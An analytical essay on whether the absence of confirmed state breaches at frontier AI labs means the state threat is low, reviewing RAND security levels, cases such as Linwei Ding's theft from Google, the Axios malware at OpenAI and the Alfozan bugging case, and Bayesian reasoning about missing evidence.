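# Does the lack of confirmed state breaches at AI labs show that the threat from states is low?

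## The argument and its two premises

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most publicly known security failures at AI companies involve criminals, careless configuration or the companies' own staff, and few involve governments. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) up to December 2025. By early December 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed that a government had stolen any.

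Some people take the lack of confirmed state breaches at AI labs as a sign that states pose little threat, while others think states are good at hiding. The disagreement matters in practice because protecting a lab against a government slows research and costs far more than protecting it against a criminal gang.

### What a lab holds

The most valuable thing in a lab is the file of model weights, the enormous list of numbers produced by training an AI model. Anyone who copies it can run the model. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, put the file for a leading model at probably several terabytes, which makes it hard but possible to smuggle out. Toner, who heads a Georgetown University center on technology and security and once sat on OpenAI's board, pointed out that the thief gets the model's abilities without the expert team, the months of research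 or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into it. The research organization RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Newer models have long overtaken both, but the reason to steal weights is that they cost far more to make than to use.

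A government that stole a model's weights could gain more than the money it saved. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that such a theft could erase a rival's technological lead, which may be years long. The thief could also remove the safeguards that make the model refuse dangerous requests, since many of them are built into the weights.

Labs also hold training techniques and know-how that make one model better than another, often called algorithmic secrets or algorithmic insights. These are much harder to protect. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), they are scattered across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to give one away. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke in March 2025 of "$100 million secrets that are a few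 lines of code", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets*. A lab might notice the traffic from several terabytes leaving a data center, but a secret overheard at dinner creates no traffic, so the absence of confirmed breaches is weaker evidence about the theft of these secrets.

Toner adds training data and chip designs to the list, though a thief could make little use of the designs without access to the most advanced chip factories. Brundage's *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* adds code, product plans, customer data and the identities of customers. A spy agency might want customer records for reasons other than building AI, such as learning which foreign officials use a model and what they ask it.

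### Who attacks, and what RAND's security levels mean

Criminals mostly want something they can sell or hold for ransom. Insiders are people with legitimate access who misuse it, out of grievance, for money or for a new employer. State operators work for a government as hackers, contractors or recruited employees, and the recruited employees are also insiders. RAND's list of 38 ways to gain access to model weights includes bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job at the lab. A case that looks like one dishonest engineer may therefore be a state operation, and outsiders may never learn which it was.

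Partly for this reason, RAND sorts attackers more by what they can do than by who they are. Its report sets out five categories of attacker, from least to most capable, and five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5. A lab's level depends on the most capable kind of operation it can probably keep away from its weights.

| Level | Operations that a lab at this level can probably stop | Examples of the safeguards |
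|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Moderate-effort or untargeted attacks by professional hackers | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | A program against insider threats, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
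| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weight storage cut off from outside networks, eight independent layers |

SL4 and SL5 differ in the attacker's priorities as much as in its skill. RAND meant SL4 to withstand the kind of operation that a top cyber power can run more than 100 times a year, and SL5 to withstand the handful that such a power cares about most. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 could not be reached with existing tools.

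These levels are expert judgments, not measurements. The specialists whom RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation.

Not every state attack requires SL4 security to stop it, either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the list of attackers that Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop, which includes criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programs that use "broad-based and non-targeted techniques". A company can therefore defend itself against some state operators and still be vulnerable to a government that targets it specifically. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports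 that recent reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Anthropic disputes that characterization.

### The argument

The reassuring reading of the public record comes down to two premises and a conclusion.

1. Nobody has publicly confirmed a state breach of an AI lab.
2. If states were a serious threat to the labs, someone would have confirmed a breach by now.

Therefore, the state threat to the labs is low.

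The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so anyone who rejects it has to find fault with one of them.

Whether Premise 1 is true depends on what counts as a lab, a breach and a confirmation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no weight theft, but the same passage mentions an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. Whether that counts as a confirmed state breach of an AI lab depends on the definitions used.

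The argument depends more on Premise 2. A theft enters the public record only after the lab notices it, someone works out who was behind it, and the victim, a government or a court says so publicly. If any of these steps fails or has not yet happened, the public record looks the same as if there had been no theft. Premise 2 assumes that this is rare.

This assumption has some basis. Labs employ people to look for intruders, and both labs and the US government have openly accused Chinese developers of misusing US models. Toner describes how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all published accounts of Chinese firms using their models for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that the US government has made similar accusations and that China has dismissed them. Labs and officials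 who talk this openly about distillation might also disclose a break-in. But distillation goes through the product that a lab sells to everyone, and complaining about it does the lab little harm. It would be much more embarrassing for a lab to admit that a foreign government had broken into its network.

Few people would hold premise 2 with certainty. It is more sensible to claim that someone would *probably* have confirmed a breach by now, which makes the conclusion only probable too.

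### Four meanings of "low threat"

The argument is also unclear because "low threat" can mean at least four things. It can mean that states seldom try to steal from labs, that they seldom succeed, that a successful theft would do little harm, or that the problem is real but less urgent than others that compete for the same money and attention. Someone can believe one of these and deny the rest, and the lack of confirmed breaches is more relevant to some than to others.

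Suppose labs discover and publish nine out of ten thefts of weights, whoever commits them, but never publish attempts they blocked. If states had stolen weights three times in the past four years, and each theft had the same independent chance of coming out, the probability that all three stayed secret would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. Under these assumptions, the lack of reported thefts is strong evidence that states have not succeeded three times. It is no evidence of how often they tried, because ten blocked attempts and ten thousand would leave the same public record. Labs' defenses may be the reason no thefts have been reported, so a lab that cut its defenses because of the silence might make a theft more likely.

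If only one theft in ten becomes public instead, the probability that three thefts all stay secret is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. We should then expect no confirmed breaches even after three successful thefts, so the lack of them is no longer much evidence about successes either.

This arithmetic does not include the harm from a theft. People who think the harm would be small have other reasons. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, doubts that stolen weights would sell for much to other governments if open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only a couple of months behind the best closed ones. That argument is about the market for weights and does not depend on how many thefts are publicly known. Banerjee also sees decent value in stealing unreleased models, so the argument covers only part of what a state might take.

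How urgently a state needs to steal model weights depends on its alternatives. CNAS (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that distillation gets around the labs' investment in protecting weights because it does not require access to them. If a government can cheaply distill a model through ordinary use, theft may be less appealing, though it may still have some appeal. Toner cautions that distillation cannot copy a model wholesale, and that public information does not settle how much it has helped Chinese developers.

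### Who holds which reading

The opposite reading is that the lack of confirmed breaches shows only that states hide their attacks well. Its best support comes from RAND's interviews, in which many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND concluded that counting only detected operations leads people to underestimate how common advanced ones are. These experts were in a position to know, but their testimony is anonymous, includes no numbers, and concerns state attacks in general rather than attacks on AI labs. People whose jobs involve classified information will also know of an unusual number of secret cases.

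Brundage observes that an AI company may get hacked without the public finding out, in which case its reputation doesn't suffer. Amodei, in the remarks that Slashdot carried, was sure that people were trying to steal algorithmic secrets and added that "they may be succeeding". Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, told The Washington Times (2024) that technology developed in the United States is "just being stolen on a routine basis". The article describes lax habits at the labs, such as staff working on laptops in coffee shops, but no particular theft to support this claim.

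The lack of confirmed breaches also does not show that states hide their intrusions well, since there would be none to confirm if states had never tried. Supporters of that view can fairly say only that the lack of confirmed breaches shows little either way. Anyone who believes that states are already inside the labs needs other evidence.

The reassuring reading is harder to attribute to anyone. The closest example is an unnamed security official at a lab, who reportedly was not worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the lab's work. The official spoke to an AI worker, an insider relayed the conversation to Gladstone AI, and Edouard Harris passed it on to The Washington Times. The official also relied on slightly different evidence, a lack of similar models rather than a lack of confirmed breaches. Harris and his brother Jeremie, Gladstone's chief executive, were baffled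 that a lab would expect thieves to show off what they had taken. Their objection is reasonable if the thief is an intelligence service that wants a model for its own use, but weaker if the thief is a company that wants customers, because it would eventually have to show its product.

No prominent writer seems to have defended the two-premise argument in print, and it may be more a habit of thought than a position, so it can only be judged on its premises.

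The next section tests premise 1. The five after it test premise 2, covering the logic of missing evidence, how an intrusion becomes public, what states have wanted in the past, theft in other industries, and signs short of a confirmed breach. The last two sections consider how much the lack of confirmed breaches should change an estimate of the threat, and which of the four meanings it supports.

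## What counts as a confirmed state breach

Testing premise 1, that nobody has publicly confirmed a state breach of an AI lab, requires a definition of such a breach. A broad one has four conditions:

1. Someone actually compromised something, and did not merely try.
2. What they compromised belonged to an AI lab.
3. Whoever did it was working for a state.
4. The victim, a government or a court has said so publicly.

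A strict definition also requires that the intruder took model weights or core secrets, meaning the research and engineering knowledge that gives a lab's models their advantage. If a state stole only a customer list, the breach would meet the broad definition but not the strict one.

### Where the conditions blur

An attack that a lab's defenses stopped is not a compromise, whoever sent it, and neither is distillation by Chinese firms.

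Deciding whose systems count is harder. Labs rent computers from cloud companies, share data with contractors and build on free software that volunteers maintain, so an intruder may reach a lab's material without touching anything the lab owns. It is similarly unclear whether to count the infiltration of Microsoft's email systems, which the International AI Safety Report mentions. In January 2024 Microsoft announced that hackers had entered its corporate email the previous November by guessing the password of an old test account. They read the mail of senior executives and of security and legal staff, and Microsoft later added that they had reached some of its source code. Microsoft blamed a group that the US and British governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

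That is a compromise by a state agency, and the victim admitted it, but it is unclear whether Microsoft was an AI lab. It ran OpenAI's models on its computers and had invested billions in the company, but in 2023 it was not training models of its own that rivaled the best. Microsoft also said the hackers first looked for what it knew about them, which has little to do with AI.

"Working for a state" can mean anything from being a salaried intelligence officer to doing an official an occasional favor. Two offenses in American law require different degrees of connection to a state. To convict someone of acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign government, prosecutors must show that the person agreed to operate under that government's direction or control. Economic espionage requires only that the person stole a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft would benefit a foreign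 government, one of its agents or an organization it controls. A person could do that without anyone in the government knowing, so the agent offense is much closer to what "working for a state" normally means.

Requiring public confirmation excludes reports from newspapers, security companies and anonymous officials, however well informed. It also makes breaches by employees harder to confirm than breaches by foreign hackers. When a government blames a foreign hacking group, most people take its word, and it rarely has to prove the accusation in court because the hackers are out of reach. If the FBI arrests an employee, the accusation remains an allegation until a jury convicts. If a state recruits staff instead of breaking into networks, its successes will therefore take longer to count as confirmed breaches.

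### Two early incidents at OpenAI

Early in 2023 an intruder got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work, and copied details about the design of the company's technology. The intruder did not reach the systems on which OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023, but did not tell the public or the FBI. The New York Times first reported the breach in July 2024. It said the executives saw no need to announce it because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners, and that they believed the intruder was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

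This was a real compromise of a lab, and what the intruder copied may have included core secrets. It does not count as a state breach because OpenAI judged that no state was involved. That judgment deserves some weight, since only OpenAI could examine its systems. But the company had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, and it did not ask the FBI, which knows far more about foreign hacking groups, to check it. After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who then worked at OpenAI, warned the board that the company was doing too little to keep the Chinese government and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. A lone hacker can expose weak security as well as a state can, so his warning does not help identify the intruder.

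OpenAI disclosed the other incident itself, in an October 2024 report on misuse of its products. A group it called SweetSpecter, which it suspected was based in China, had emailed employees at their work and personal addresses. The sender posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help with an error and attached a file that would have installed spyware if opened. OpenAI said the attempts failed and that its filters had kept the emails out of work inboxes. The security company Proofpoint had described what looks like the same campaign in May 2024. It said the campaign targeted fewer than ten people, all apparently connected to one leading American AI organization, which it did not name.

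The SweetSpecter emails compromised nothing, as far as anyone has said, so the case doesn't count as a confirmed state breach under either definition. The link to a state is also weak, because "based in China" describes where a group is located, not who pays it. The emails are still relevant to how often states try to breach labs, which is one of the four meanings of "low threat". If SweetSpecter works for the Chinese government, at least one state had tried to get into a leading lab by 2024.

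### The theft from Google

Linwei Ding's theft is the best documented of the group. Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and the spring of 2023 he copied confidential material into a notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. This method helped him avoid immediate detection. The files described the chips that Google uses to train AI models and the software that makes thousands of those chips work together as a supercomputer.

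While still working at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese startup and then founded another. Google grew suspicious in late 2023, when it learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as a chief executive. Prosecutors charged him with stealing trade secrets in March 2024 and added charges of economic espionage in February 2025. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury found him guilty of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven counts of economic espionage.

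The espionage counts in that verdict concern whom Ding meant to benefit, and prosecutors supported them mainly with evidence of his plans. Late in 2023, months after uploading the files, he applied to a government-sponsored talent program in Shanghai and wrote of helping China reach an international standard in computing infrastructure. Prosecutors also argued that he intended to help two organizations under the Chinese government's control. They did not need to show that any official had asked for the files, paid for them or received them, so the verdict is not a finding that he spied for China.

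A jury's verdict is not always final, since the trial judge can set it aside for lack of evidence and a defendant can appeal. The outcome of the espionage counts makes only a limited difference to how the case is classified, because neither result would establish that Ding was working for a government when he took the files. If the counts stand, a court has found that he meant the theft to benefit the Chinese state, and if they are overturned, the case is still a theft by someone who had business plans in China.

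The case meets the other conditions more clearly. Google is the parent of Google DeepMind, and its models train on the kind of chips Ding described, so most people would accept that he stole core secrets from a frontier lab. The case fails the strict definition only because Ding seems to have acted for himself. Replacing "was working for a state" with "meant to benefit a state" in that definition would make this a confirmed case.

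That change has some merit, because a lab that loses its chip designs to a rival country is no better off if no government directed the thief. But the argument that the threat is low is about what governments do, and a thief who acts on his own is poor evidence of how hard any government is trying. Ding's case is therefore more useful for estimating how much AI technology may reach China than for estimating how often the Chinese state attacks the labs.

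### North Korean malware inside OpenAI

In the Axios compromise, by contrast, the attackers' ties to a state are fairly clear, but the damage to the lab is not. Axios is a free software package that lets programs send and receive data over the web, and programmers download it tens of millions of times a week. On March 31, 2026, attackers who had taken over a maintainer's account published versions containing malware. Google attributed the attack to UNC1069, a North Korean group that mostly pursues money, especially cryptocurrency.

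OpenAI was one of the companies that downloaded a poisoned version. It used Axios in an automated workflow that signs its Mac applications. Signing attaches a digital certificate to a program so that a customer's computer can check that the program comes from OpenAI. Anyone who stole that certificate could have passed off malware as an OpenAI product. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the attackers had reached user data or intellectual property or had altered its software. It thought they had probably not obtained the certificate either, but replaced it as a precaution.

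Whether OpenAI was compromised depends on how the word is defined. An outsider's hostile code ran inside a company workflow that also held a valuable certificate, which is literally a compromise. The outsider apparently gained nothing, though, so a more practical definition would exclude the event. Both definitions are reasonable, and security staff would treat the event as serious under either one.

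The confirmation is also open to dispute. OpenAI confirmed the incident, but the detailed case against North Korea came from Google, which was neither the victim nor a government. Google's finding is therefore not enough by itself to meet the fourth condition as written. But Google's analysts track such groups professionally, and it would be hard to defend a rule that excludes their findings while accepting a one-line government statement.

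Even if the case counts, it provides little evidence about the threat that worries the labs most. The attackers poisoned a package that a vast number of organizations use, and there is no sign that they were targeting OpenAI. But the case does show that a state-linked group can get its code running inside a leading lab without targeting it, which raises the concern that a group that did target a lab might be able to do more.

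### The recorder behind the television

The newest case could still become a confirmed state breach, but no jury has heard it, and prosecutors' claims about the defendant, Abdulrahman Alfozan, remain allegations. Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found an audio recorder with encrypted contents on about September 30, 2026, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had hidden it there in toilet paper about two days earlier. Executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. Alfozan was not authorized to enter the room, and security cameras recorded him nearby on several dates.

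The FBI arrested him on October 9, and OpenAI fired him. He faces one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors can prove that charge without mentioning a foreign state, so the verdict alone would not show whether a state breach occurred.

The suggestion that a state was involved came from statements around the charge. In the announcement of the arrest, Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, spoke of safeguarding American intellectual property from "foreign threats". On October 18 prosecutors went further in a memo asking the court to keep Alfozan in jail. According to *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly*, by Associated Press reporters Ortutay and Marcelo (2026), prosecutors wrote that Alfozan was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who had repeatedly tried to recruit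 him for a new AI venture in Saudi Arabia. Alfozan had replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested. Prosecutors also wrote that his wife and young son had left the country the day after his arrest, on tickets that a Saudi military official had booked and paid for.

The memo said Alfozan appeared to have "considerable support from a foreign government". In context, that phrase was about whether he would stay for his trial. ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026) notes that prosecutors pointed out that Saudi Arabia has no extradition treaty with the United States. They did not commit to a motive for the recording. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) quotes them as saying that he might have wanted to further his own business prospects, to aid a foreign government, or both.

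His lawyers have an innocent explanation for most of this. They told the court that Alfozan had bought the family's one-way tickets more than two weeks before the alleged bugging, because the couple planned to spend about two months of paternity leave in Saudi Arabia. They also said he had lived in the United States for 15 years and was weeks away from a citizenship interview. After he pleaded not guilty on November 6, they said the military official was his wife's brother-in-law and that his wife had left because of a visa problem, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Wall Street Journal.

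The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles also sent the court a letter offering to pay Alfozan's bail, whatever the amount. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse compared the letter to a blank check, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*, and at the October hearing he kept Alfozan in jail as a flight risk. The letter is weaker evidence of spying than it may seem, because Saudi diplomats have also paid bail in ordinary criminal cases. One was that of Abdulrahman Noorah, a student in Oregon who was charged over a fatal hit-and-run and vanished in 2017, shortly before his trial. His disappearance gives a judge reason to worry about flight, but the bail payment shows that the Saudi government may help a citizen whose alleged crime has nothing to do with the state.

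The job offer is harder to interpret. A recruiter trying to hire an OpenAI engineer for a new company may want only the engineer's skills, or may also hope to get OpenAI's secrets. In an absolute monarchy, a royal's business venture and a state project are also hard to tell apart. Even if prosecutors proved that Alfozan made the recordings to impress this contact, people could still disagree about whether he was working for a state.

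In November the allegations about what he took grew more serious. Prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI "throughout September 2026", according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi National Charged In OpenAI Bugging To Be Released* (2026). Many of the recordings allegedly touched on possible trade secrets. If the dates are right, the device found on September 30 cannot have made most of the recordings, since it had been in place for only about two days. Prosecutors also accused him of uploading files to Dropbox and photographing confidential ones, Moon (2026) reported on November 24 in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. OpenAI had said it found no proof he took source code or customer data, according to Constantin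 (2026) in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*. The two accounts are compatible because a recorded strategy meeting is neither code nor customer data, though it could be more valuable than either.

How Alfozan allegedly got the recorder is weak evidence against the involvement of an intelligence service. OpenAI has called the device sophisticated and designed to evade detection, but investigators say he used his wife's account with an AI chatbot to research how to build a continuous recorder, add live listening and encrypt the memory card. A professional service could have supplied a finished device and would probably have told him not to leave a record of such questions. But the evidence would be the same if a contact had only encouraged him and left the method to him.

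By late November, Alfozan's lawyers were arguing in a motion for his release that the spy theory had collapsed. They said prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defense was wrong to presume their investigation was complete. On November 24 Judge Tse sided with the defense, saying "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," and agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond. He would pay half himself, and three old friends would guarantee the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026).

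That remark describes what prosecutors had put before the court by that date. A bail hearing decides whether a defendant should wait for trial in jail, and the judge did not rule on whether Saudi Arabia was involved. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reports that prosecutors have since asked for Alfozan to be returned to custody, again because of his ties to Saudi Arabia. His attorney says Alfozan has complied with every condition of his release, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). The trial is due to begin on January 20, 2027.

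Prosecutors have said that more serious charges may follow. A conviction for acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia would make this case a confirmed state breach under the broad definition. If the recordings also contained core secrets, it would be the first case to meet the strict definition.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Something compromised? | Belonged to a lab? | Actor worked for a state? | Victim, government or court said so? | Weights or core secrets taken? |
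|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI forum, 2023 | Yes | Yes | No, in OpenAI's judgment | No | Possibly |
| Phishing of OpenAI staff, 2024 | No | Yes (the target) | Suspected | Only as a suspicion | No |
| Microsoft email, 2023–24 | Yes | Disputable | Yes | Yes | None reported |
| Ding and Google, 2022–23 | Yes | Yes | Not shown | No; the jury ruled on whom he meant to benefit | Yes, secrets |
| Axios package, 2026 | Disputable | Yes (the workflow) | Yes, according to Google | Disputable | No evidence of it |
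| Alfozan and OpenAI, 2026 | Alleged | Yes | Not charged | No | Alleged |

No case meets every condition of the strict definition. Whether any case meets the broad definition depends on judgment calls. The breach of Microsoft's email counts if Microsoft was an AI lab. The Axios case counts if hostile code that apparently took nothing is a compromise, and if Google's attribution is reliable enough.

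Each side can therefore win the argument over premise 1 by choosing its definition, without getting any facts wrong. Someone who thinks states are a minor threat can count only cases where weights or core secrets were stolen and the thief was proven to work for a government, and will find none. Under a broader definition, someone who thinks states are already inside the labs can point to the North Korean malware that ran in OpenAI's signing workflow and call premise 1 false.

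Both premises have to use the same definition, and the definition that protects one weakens the other. Under the strict definition, premise 2 becomes the claim that if states were a serious threat, someone would by now have confirmed a state theft of weights or core secrets. That is a lot to expect, since the theft of a secret may leave no trace. Premise 2 is easier to believe under the broad definition, because malware in a popular software package hits so many victims that one of them is likely to raise the alarm, and outside analysts can study the code. But premise 1 may already be false under that definition. The argument looks strongest when someone uses the strict definition to show that the record is empty, then slips into the broad one to claim that any breach would have come out.

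The opposite side can make the same kind of switch. The Axios compromise may refute premise 1 in its broad form, but that would not show that the conclusion is false. The compromise is very weak evidence that any government has a frontier model's weights, because the group behind it was seeking money and reached OpenAI by accident.

The strict definition is better for judging whether states have succeeded in the thefts that labs fear most. Under that definition, premise 1 was true in early December 2026, but only because Ding apparently had no government employer and nobody has proved that Alfozan had one. The reassuring argument then depends on the more demanding form of premise 2.

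## When the absence of evidence is evidence of absence

Premise 2 is that if states were a serious threat to the labs, someone would have confirmed a breach by now. People often reason this way. In an opinion piece for the Illinois Times, the philosopher Sanford Goldberg calls it the "no news shortcut". Someone who has heard nothing about the Eiffel Tower collapsing can safely assume it is still standing. But one of Goldberg's friends refused to believe that extreme world poverty had fallen sharply over two decades, because he thought he would have heard about it. It had fallen, but the news had hardly covered it.

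Two well-known pieces on this kind of reasoning have contradictory titles but compatible arguments. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, the medical statisticians Altman and Bland (1995) warned doctors against reading too much into clinical trials that found nothing. In *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, the rationality writer Yudkowsky (2007) argued from probability theory that finding nothing is always at least weak evidence that nothing is there. Altman and Bland were asking whether finding nothing settles a question, while Yudkowsky was asking whether it should change anyone's estimate at all. How much the estimate should change depends on how many times likelier finding nothing would be if the thing were absent than if it were present.

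### The basic calculation

That number is the confirmation probability, d, which is the chance that someone would have publicly confirmed a state intrusion by now if one had happened. We assume for the moment that nobody confirms an intrusion that did not happen.

Suppose states have broken into 100 of 200 labs, once each. If d is 0.9, 90 of the break-ins become public. That leaves 110 labs with a clean public record, including 10 that states have broken into. The chance of a break-in is 50% for a lab picked at random from all 200, but 10 in 110, or about 9%, for one picked from those with a clean record.

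If d is only 0.1, 10 break-ins become public and 190 labs have a clean record. States have broken into 90 of those 190, so a clean record lowers the chance that a lab has been broken into only slightly, from 50% to about 47%.

The general rule is easiest to write in odds, meaning the probability that something happened divided by the probability that it did not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. If a state broke in, the chance of seeing no confirmation is 1 − d. If no state did, the chance is 1. So:

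odds after silence = odds before × (1 − d)

| Estimate before | After silence, d = 0.1 | After silence, d = 0.5 | After silence, d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| 50% | 47% | 33% | 9% |
| 90% | 89% | 82% | 47% |

Two people can therefore look at the same lack of confirmed breaches, reason correctly, and still disagree about whether a state has broken in, because they may have started from different estimates or assumed different values of d. But someone who started at 90% and expects the labs to find and publish nearly every breach ends at the same 47% as someone who started at 50% and expects them to publish almost none.

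The rule covers a single intrusion. If there were several, each with an independent chance d of coming out, the factor 1 − d would apply once for each, as in the earlier example of three thefts. The lack of confirmed breaches is therefore evidence against a large number of intrusions even when d is low. If d is 0.1, ten intrusions have only a 35% chance of all staying secret, and thirty have a 4% chance.

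### Why silence cannot raise the estimate

If a confirmed breach would be a sign that states are inside the labs, probability theory rules out treating the lack of confirmed breaches as a sign of the same thing. Some people do treat it that way, reasoning that the states are hiding well. In the four-step proof below, H stands for "a state has broken in" and E for "someone confirms a breach".

1. Either someone confirms a breach or nobody does. A person's estimate of H before finding out must equal the average of the two estimates they would hold afterward, each weighted by how likely that outcome is: P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E).
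2. If both outcomes are possible, this average lies between the two estimates that go into it, unless they are equal.
3. A confirmed breach would raise the estimate, so P(H | E) is higher than P(H).
4. P(H | not E) must then be lower than P(H).

Yudkowsky calls this rule *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, in an essay of that name. The rule limits the size of the change as well as its direction. If someone starts at 50% and believes d is 0.1, they should expect a 5% chance of a confirmation, which would raise their estimate to 100%. The other 95% of the time there is no confirmation, and their estimate falls only to about 47%, because a likely fall must be small to balance an unlikely large rise.

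This is also a problem for people who find the silence reassuring. If it has greatly lowered their estimate of the threat, they must have thought beforehand that news of a breach was fairly likely. In the example with d at 0.9, the chance of a confirmation was 45%. Someone who never expected to read about a state theft, however many there were, has learned almost nothing from not reading about one.

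The essay takes its main example from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. The courts treated a wicked life as evidence of guilt, but they treated a good life the same way, on the grounds that witches try to seem virtuous. Anyone who finds the lack of confirmed breaches suspicious can check for the same fault by asking what they would have concluded from a confirmed breach.

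### Earl Warren's ominous sign

A notorious case of this error is the testimony that Earl Warren, later Chief Justice of the United States, gave to a congressional committee in San Francisco in February 1942, less than three months after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. In *Testimony of Hon. Earl Warren, Attorney General of the State of California* (Warren 1942), he complained that many people took the lack of sabotage in California since the war began to mean that nobody had planned any. He called it "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". He said that it, perhaps more than any other factor, convinced him that sabotage would come and that the enemy had already chosen the time. The chairman suggested that saboteurs would be fools to reveal themselves before an attack on the coast. Warren agreed, and added that scattered acts of sabotage would have alerted the authorities.

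The government then removed about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry, most of them American citizens, from the West Coast. In the 1980s, a federal commission found no documented case of any of them committing sabotage or espionage there.

Warren was right that the lack of sabotage did not prove that nobody was planning it, and that saboteurs waiting for an invasion would have kept quiet. At best, this means quiet was certain if a secret network existed. But quiet was also close to certain if there was no network. The likelihood ratio is then about 1, so the lack of sabotage should not have changed Warren's estimate of the chance that a network existed. A good explanation for why evidence is missing can stop its absence from counting against a theory, but cannot by itself make that absence support the theory.

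A small part of the claim holds if we distinguish two kinds of saboteur. Suppose someone in 1942 gave a 10% chance to a disciplined network that would wait for orders, a 10% chance to a few angry individuals acting alone, and an 80% chance to no saboteurs at all. Suppose also that the individuals would have had a 50% chance of doing something noticeable by February. After two quiet months, the probability of the individuals falls to about 5%, and that of the disciplined network rises from 10% to about 10.5%. Silence can therefore make a disciplined enemy slightly more probable by making careless ones less likely, but the chance that there are any saboteurs still falls, from 20% to about 16%.

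Even that rise is far too small for Warren's purpose. If an outcome was 95% likely from the start, seeing it can multiply the probability of a theory by at most 1/0.95, an increase of about 5%. Almost anyone would have considered no sabotage the most likely outcome, so it could not reasonably have convinced him more than any other factor. To claim even the small rise, he would have had to treat an early act of sabotage as evidence against a disciplined network, and nothing in his testimony suggests that he would have.

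Warren made the same mistake later in the hearing, this time about a lack of tips. He had asked about 40 district attorneys and 40 sheriffs whether any Japanese resident had ever given them information about subversive activities. All said no, and he found this "almost unbelievable", since German and Italian residents supplied many informants. But a community would have produced no tips whether it was hiding a plot or knew of none. The contrast with the other groups might have been informative if he had known how many of their tips were true, or how willing each group was to talk to the police, but he told the committee neither.

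The same arithmetic applies to AI labs. If states are stealing from them, the lack of confirmed breaches should make it somewhat more likely that the thieves are skilled rather than clumsy. It should also slightly lower the probability that states are stealing at all.

### When "I would have heard" is a good reason

Altman and Bland's warning concerns searches that had little chance of finding anything. They describe a trial that compared a drug with another treatment for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled only 100. Even if the treatments had differed by as much as the researchers thought worthwhile, the trial had only a 5% chance of producing a statistically significant result. It found no significant difference, and the researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their data were compatible with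 cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart.

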